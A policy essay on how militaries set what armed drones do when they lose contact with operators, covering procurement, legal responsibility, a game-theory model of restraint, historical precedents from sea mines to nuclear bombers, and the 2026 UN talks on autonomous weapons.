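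The public plans cover buying, testing, training and careers but not lost-link settings, though they could still affect who chooses those settings. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in an October letter that each regional command should build its own mix of systems. Two commands might then use the same munition with different defaults, which makes sense if one expects to fight over open ocean and the other near towns.

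West and Strasiser also want competitions, exercises and combat performance to determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. If the judges count only hits, a drone that holds fire after losing its link will score worse than one that strikes. A cautious default would benefit its maker only if the competition included civilian vehicles and penalized attacks on them.

Who runs the tests also matters. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational testing, so the organization responsible for getting drones to units quickly would also judge whether their defaults work. Liang reports that the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

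In a September memo, Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be finished within 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, and for a signed explanation of every rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover attack drones. If the Pentagon extended these rules to them, a lawyer with doubts about a lost-link setting would have less time to investigate it and more paperwork for refusing to approve it.

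### Ukraine, Russia, Britain and China

In Ukraine, frontline units have shaped much of the technology. CSIS traces Delta, the country's battlefield management software, to a digital map that volunteers began drawing in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas. Ukraine now fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. A ministry would find it very hard to enforce a single lost-link rule across that many designs, so manufacturers and units probably make much of the choice. A unit that picks its own guidance modules can adapt quickly to new jamming, but neighboring units may not know how its drones behave when they lose contact.

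Allied governments have also tried to influence Ukraine's choice. Estonia's defense minister, for example, raised the idea of kill switches for Ukraine's long-range drones, in effect asking Ukraine to adopt a particular default.

Russian units have similarly built their own software, while Moscow has effectively shelved a 20-year-old project for a central command network. CSIS also describes Russia's V2U program as "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has." The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no modem, so the designers had already made the decision, because a crew can't set a drone to return when it loses contact if it never had contact.

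Britain and China have published general positions on autonomous weapons, but neither position specifies which lost-link setting their crews load. In a 2022 policy statement, Britain's defense ministry opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement, but accepted that people could provide this involvement by setting a system's operating limits in advance. A carefully chosen lost-link setting might therefore count as human involvement. At UN talks in 2018, China said that one defining feature of the autonomous weapons that concerned it was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A munition that hunts for targets without contact but disarms itself after 20 minutes might not meet that definition.

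### Can a unit quietly change the setting?

Under the US directive, commanders need senior approval before they modify or use a weapon in a way that makes it autonomous. Changes made after initial operational testing require new tests to confirm that safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "attacking," and may have to retest the whole system if someone changes how it moves between states. A lost-link default is a rule for moving between states, because it determines which state the weapon enters when contact fails.

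A crew that picks another option from a tested menu hasn't changed the weapon in this sense, but one that installs new software to let the drone hunt for targets by itself clearly has. Raising the time limit on an approved attack from 10 minutes to 60 is harder to classify, because the weapon enters the same states as before but can stay in the most dangerous one six times as long.

Changing the setting might take little engineering on some weapons. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out an entire mission on their own, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. If a restriction like this is only a software permission, anyone with the password that protects it could remove it.

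Units may have good reasons to change a setting. An officer may know that the last civilians left a district a year ago, which the manufacturer and the Pentagon's lawyers did not know. An army could let crews switch to a more cautious setting but require a named commander's approval for a less cautious one. The munition would check a digital signature on its settings before arming, and the launch station would keep a copy, since a one-way munition usually destroys its records when it explodes. The army would still have to define "more cautious" for each mission, because a drone that falls on a town can also kill people.

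A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 addresses a small part of this problem. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and software teams must record which AI models and versions they used. These rules would help investigators trace a bad default to the people who wrote it, but they don't apply to a sergeant who changes a setting in the field.

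### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a munition loses its link, continues its mission under the factory setting and hits a bus. The operator loaded the mission but never opened the settings menu. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is a reasonable starting point, but the chain of command includes many people, and the official didn't say how to divide responsibility among them.

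To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended the harm or knew it would follow, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An operator who didn't know that the munition would continue its mission after losing contact probably meets neither standard. The case is stronger against a commander who chose that setting for a road full of civilian traffic, or who heard about earlier wrong strikes and left the setting alone. Even then the law is unsettled. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike would be responsible.

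Moral responsibility seems to fall most on whoever could have chosen a different setting and had good reason to. The US directive requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions the system will perform. If the screen displayed "on lost link: continue to target" before launch, the operator shares the responsibility. If the setting was in an advanced menu that nobody taught crews to open, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the interface, bought the weapon and planned the training.

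Manufacturers have some protection in US courts. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A lost-link default that the Pentagon specified would probably meet this test, but one that the company picked and no official examined might not.

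Everyone may also have acted reasonably. The officials may have allowed strikes only on preselected targets, the testers may have found no fault, and the commander may have believed the road was empty. Perhaps no individual would then be guilty of anything, but the state could still owe compensation because international law makes it responsible for the conduct of its armed forces.

An army could make responsibility clearer by requiring a named commander to sign for the default setting on each type of mission. The commander would have to know what the setting was, and could not later claim that the manufacturer had chosen it. But someone who launches hundreds of drones a night will sign one standing order for all of them, so the signature would show who accepted the risk but not whether anyone had considered the risk at a particular place.

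## Whether restraint can survive military competition

An army that prefers a cautious default may still drop it because it expects a rival to do the same. If Petraeus and Flanagan are right that the side waiting for human approval will lose, each army will eventually let its weapons strike after losing contact with their operators, even if its lawyers and officers would prefer otherwise. The strength of this pressure depends on what an army gains by going first, what it loses by holding back alone, and how much accidental harm the weapons do.

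### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states each choose a default for all their armed drones when the link fails: restraint (stop) or completion (finish the mission). The numbers here are invented for illustration. If only one state chooses completion, it gains *g* = 1 and its rival loses *l* = 3, since losing a town usually hurts more than taking one helps. If both choose completion, neither gains an advantage over the other. Each state that chooses completion also causes accidents, such as strikes on neutral ships, that harm both states by *e*. The table shows the result for one of the two states.

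| Choices | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It completes, its rival restrains | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| It restrains, its rival completes | −3.5 | −5 | −7 |
| Both complete | −1 | −4 | −8 |

When *e* is 0.5, a state does better by completing the mission, regardless of what its rival does. Both states therefore complete and get −1 each, though each would have got 0 if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that competition will destroy restraint.

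With *e* at 2, a state does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint is stable, because a state that breaks it falls from 0 to −1, but mutual completion is stable too. A state should restrain itself if it puts the probability that its rival will do so above

(*l* − *e*) / (*l* − *g*),

which is one half here. If *e* were 1.5, the state would need to be 75 percent confident, and if it were 2.5, only 25 percent.

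When *e* is 4, a state does better with restraint even if its rival completes every mission, because its payoff is −7 rather than −8. It suffers from its rival's accidents either way and gains nothing by causing more of its own.

So competition necessarily ends restraint only when accidents do little harm compared with the advantage of going first. Nobody has measured these quantities for real armies, and they differ between countries. For a country fighting for its survival, *l* might be 10 instead of 3. At *e* = 4, restraint would then be the better choice only if the country were at least 67 percent confident that its enemy was holding back too, whereas with *l* = 3 it is better in every case.

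Governments also have to rely on their estimates of the harm from accidents, which may be wrong. Disconnected weapons send back no video of their mistakes, so two governments might believe that *e* is 0.5 when it is really 4. Both would then choose completion and lose 8. They could change the setting back afterward, which is much easier than rebuilding a fleet.

A narrower kind of restraint is easier to sustain. Suppose both states may finish attacks on targets a person has marked, and restraint only bars software from choosing new ones. Each state gives up less, so *g* might fall to 0.5 and *l* to 1.5, while *e* should fall only a little, because weapons that search alone cause most of the dangerous errors. At *e* = 2, each state would then restrain itself without needing to trust the other.

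### Races, and talk of races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, which slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster that ruins everyone.

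The danger grows with enmity, the paper's term for how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be. The loss *l* has a similar effect in the game above. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut its precautions.

This result about information doesn't carry over directly to lost-link settings. Learning that a rival has better drones might well make an army less careful, but learning that the rival's drones stop when jammed would make restraint more attractive at *e* = 2. The model also has a single race with one winner, after which nobody can change course, whereas armies can revise a default between sorties and learn from accidents.

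In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition in military AI, because military spending isn't growing at the abnormal rates that scholars mean by the term and AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still worries that armies will field systems before testing them properly. In *Killer Apps* (2019), he wrote that a perceived race that leads everyone to deploy unsafe systems is a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

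His point about perception matters most in the middle column of the table. If officials on both sides keep hearing that the other will inevitably let its weapons continue without communications, each may put the chance of the other's restraint below one half. Both will then choose to have their weapons complete the mission, even though neither wanted to.

### Sea mines and torpedoes

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking fishing boats and coastal traders after the fighting ended. China's delegation told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. The convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and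 torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

The rule that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour is the closest treaty precedent for a lost-link default, because the hour begins when whoever laid the mine loses control of it. The rule was a compromise between Britain, which wanted to ban such mines altogether, and other navies, which wanted to be able to drop them in the path of a pursuing ship.

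The convention was legally weak from the start. It applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia never did, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Governments whose mines fell short of the standard had promised only to convert them "as soon as possible." Both sides laid tens of thousands of mines, and many anchored ones stayed live after storms tore them loose.

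Navies used unanchored mines less, probably because a drifting mine can float back to the fleet that released it. A country with few ships at sea has less to fear. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Department of Defense accused Iraq of releasing drifting mines that did not become harmless. In March 2022, stray mines from the war in Ukraine reached the Turkish and Romanian coasts, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

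The torpedo rule has held much better. Navies generally build combat torpedoes to sink at the end of their run, which requires little more than letting water in. Sinking also keeps the torpedo away from friendly ships and from enemy engineers who could study it. The rule doesn't prevent any hits, because it applies only after a torpedo has missed.

Armies would lose little by obeying a rule that a drone must disarm after failing to find its target, just as navies lose little by obeying the rule that a torpedo must become harmless after it misses. Requiring a drone to disarm as soon as it loses contact would prevent some hits, so the good record of the torpedo rule is weak evidence that armies would obey this stricter rule.

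### Landmines that switch themselves off

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how long antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can remain live. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

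Hand-laid mines do not need these features if the army marks, fences and monitors the minefield. Governments could also delay meeting the technical standards for up to nine years, and Russia, China and Pakistan were among those that did.

Compliance has been uneven. The United States moved to self-destructing mines early, partly because its own troops have to cross ground it has mined. But self-destruct mechanisms can fail more often in war than in tests. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2002 that US forces had used about 117,000 self-destructing landmines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 12 should have been left over. A clearance contractor working in only one of seven sectors of Kuwait found well over a thousand. Russia is a party to the protocol, yet since 2022 it has laid large numbers of older mines without self-destruct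 mechanisms in Ukraine, where an army on a moving front can hardly fence and monitor every minefield.

The rival treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans antipersonnel mines outright. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, but all five remain bound by Amended Protocol II. In the United States, President Obama restricted antipersonnel mines, President Trump relaxed the restrictions and President Biden restored them, but none of them brought back mines that stay live indefinitely. In both cases, governments under pressure abandoned or loosened a ban on the mines but kept the requirement that mines switch themselves off. That requirement restricts an army less than a ban does, so *l* is smaller.

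### Bombers that turned back without an order

From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command could launch its nuclear bombers on a warning of attack without having decided to go to war. The crews flew to a point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a bomber whose radio failed also turned back. The command first called this procedure "fail safe" and later "positive control."

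During the Cold War, US nuclear bombers had to turn back unless they received an order to attack. No treaty required this rule, but the United States kept it because it was militarily useful. Bombers on the ground were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and the rule let a commander get them into the air on doubtful evidence without starting a war. However, it applied to crewed aircraft that could fly home, which most one-way munitions can't do.

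The bombers' default of turning back unless ordered to attack had an obvious weakness, since an enemy could have sent the whole force back by cutting off communications. The Air Force kept the default but built more ways to deliver the order, including command posts that were always airborne from 1961. Missiles, which nobody could recall, also gave the United States another way to retaliate. Restraint was less complete among senior commanders, some of whom President Eisenhower had authorized in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him.

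The American rule that bomber crews turn back unless ordered to continue did little to reassure Moscow. In April 1958, the Soviet Union complained at the UN Security Council about bombers flying toward its territory. The Americans could explain the rule, but the Soviets had no way to confirm that crews would follow it.

### Checking a rival's software

A lost-link default is even harder to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that disarms when jammed can look identical to one that keeps searching for targets. An inspector would have to read the software, which contains secrets about sensors and radio codes that an enemy could exploit. At the UN in September 2026, Türkiye said that nothing in the text under discussion should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

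If a state agreed to inspections and 5 percent of its drones had the forbidden setting, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the state could load different settings an hour after the inspectors left. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that a drone is running approved software at the time of the check, and a sealed chip could keep checking afterward, but few armies would let a rival put a chip in their weapons.

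Testing the drone's behavior could also mislead inspectors, because its software could disarm it over their test range and let it attack everywhere else. Volkswagen sold some 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize an emissions test and cut emissions during it. Regulators had access to the cars and still took years to discover this.

In wartime, an army can jam enemy drones and watch what they do. This gives it some evidence of the settings in use that week, but a drone that disarms may leave the same hole in a field as one that tries to strike and misses. Wreckage is better evidence, but only of what a weapon could do. Anyone who opened up one of Russia's V2Us could see that it had no modem, but a time limit of 10 or 60 minutes is stored in memory, which the explosion usually destroys.

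Slow detection makes a bargain harder to keep. In an example that again uses the first column of the table, each round lasts a month, and both states restrain themselves until one catches the other cheating. After that, both complete missions for good. A state that cheats gains 0.5 a month until its rival notices and loses 1 a month from then on. If the rival notices after one month, cheating brings no net gain as long as the contest has at least a one in three chance of continuing each month. If the rival takes a year to notice, that chance has to be at least 91 percent.

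Some hardware is easier to inspect than software. A drone without a recognition computer can't pick its own targets, and an engineer can check whether a fuze can return to a safe state. An agreement based on such features would be cruder than a graded default but easier to trust. Its main weakness is that a workshop can add a cheap guidance module later.

### The UN negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

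Under the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure that people can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. A munition out of contact can't receive an order to deactivate, so it would need such a mechanism to comply. But the draft doesn't specify what should trigger the mechanism, so a munition that disarmed ten minutes after losing its link and one that searched for targets until its battery died might both comply.

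A July 2026 draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep it. The draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature, a safeguard that ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked to have restored.

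Governments were far apart on loss of contact at the last session, from August 31 to September 4. One proposal would have had people retain the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system," a requirement that a disconnected munition could hardly meet. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it called impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel said people could exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Even the ICRC said the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects in a particular attack. The ICRC regarded the listed measures as a minimum, while Canada did not think all of them had to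 be met.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on the night of September 4. The report defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained, according to that day's United Nations transcript. A drone that can hunt by itself after losing contact would seem to count, even if operators normally choose its targets. The US directive instead defines such weapons by how their makers intend them to operate. In den Bosch added that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they identified it themselves, for example as a particular formation. The narrower kind of mission completion, in which a drone only finishes an attack on such a target, would apparently fall outside the report's definition.

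It is less clear how much of the deactivation clause survived. When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he mentioned measures of human control in general terms but not deactivation. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said each state should choose its own methods of control. Türkiye had already said it understood the text to create no new obligations and not to require constant direct control.

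The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons. On November 21, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will recommend its legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement," according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

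Russia led the opposition, and diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian. The United States also hesitated to accept a binding treaty, though the diplomats said its delegates had looked for a compromise. China and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine has much to lose by holding back alone, but a treaty that also bound Russia would suit it well, and being open to a protocol commits it to nothing until someone has drafted the terms.

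Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia couldn't veto it but wouldn't take part either, and the five countries that abandoned the landmine ban did so because of Russia, which had never joined. A SIPRI researcher argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments are considering options besides a binding treaty. A modest option for lost-link settings would be for each army to publish the longest time its weapons may attack without contact. Rivals couldn't verify the number, but a wreck or a recorded strike might occasionally disprove it.

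### What restrains armies without a treaty

Fear of hitting one's own side is probably the most dependable reason for restraint, because it works whether or not the rival holds back. In October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 of the crew. The US Navy had reason to want torpedoes that shut down if they turn around, even without a treaty. Suppose that in the game, a state that completes missions also suffers a private loss from strikes on its own troops. At *e* = 0.5, mutual restraint is stable if that loss is above 0.5, and restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does if the loss is above 2.5.

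This fear is strongest near the front, where friendly troops are close to the target. Two hundred kilometers behind enemy lines there are none, and the people at risk are mostly civilians. Armies that respond only to this fear would use cautious defaults in close support of infantry and let long-range drones complete their missions after losing contact. That is the wrong way round for civilians, because the situation has more time to change during a long flight without contact.

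Allies have influence if they supply the weapons. When the United States agreed in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, it sent only types that become inert when their batteries run down, within two weeks. Ukraine couldn't override this by changing a setting. The Baltic governments had less influence over the long-range drones that Ukraine builds itself.

Domestic law can restrain an army even when its rival has no such law, but the government that made the law can usually change it. The US directive requires reviews as a matter of policy, and they can be waived for urgent need. Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver when an enemy seems to be gaining an advantage. Laws passed by a legislature are harder to change quickly than policy. Russia has no comparable public rule, so American officials may come to see their own as a disadvantage.

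Reciprocity works best when each side can see what the other is doing. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other in battle, partly because a gas attack is unmistakable and the victim could have retaliated with gas. A strike by a disconnected drone looks much like one guided by an operator, so an army may not know that its rival is letting drones strike after they lose contact.

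Accidents can also end a bargain that both sides want to keep. In the summer of 1940, Germany and Britain were still holding back from bombing each other's capitals. On the night of August 24, German bombers that had apparently lost their way dropped bombs on central London. Britain bombed Berlin the next night without waiting to find out whether the first bombs had been a mistake. Hitler promised revenge, and the mass bombing of London began on September 7. Historians disagree about how much the navigation error mattered, because Germany had other reasons to attack the city.
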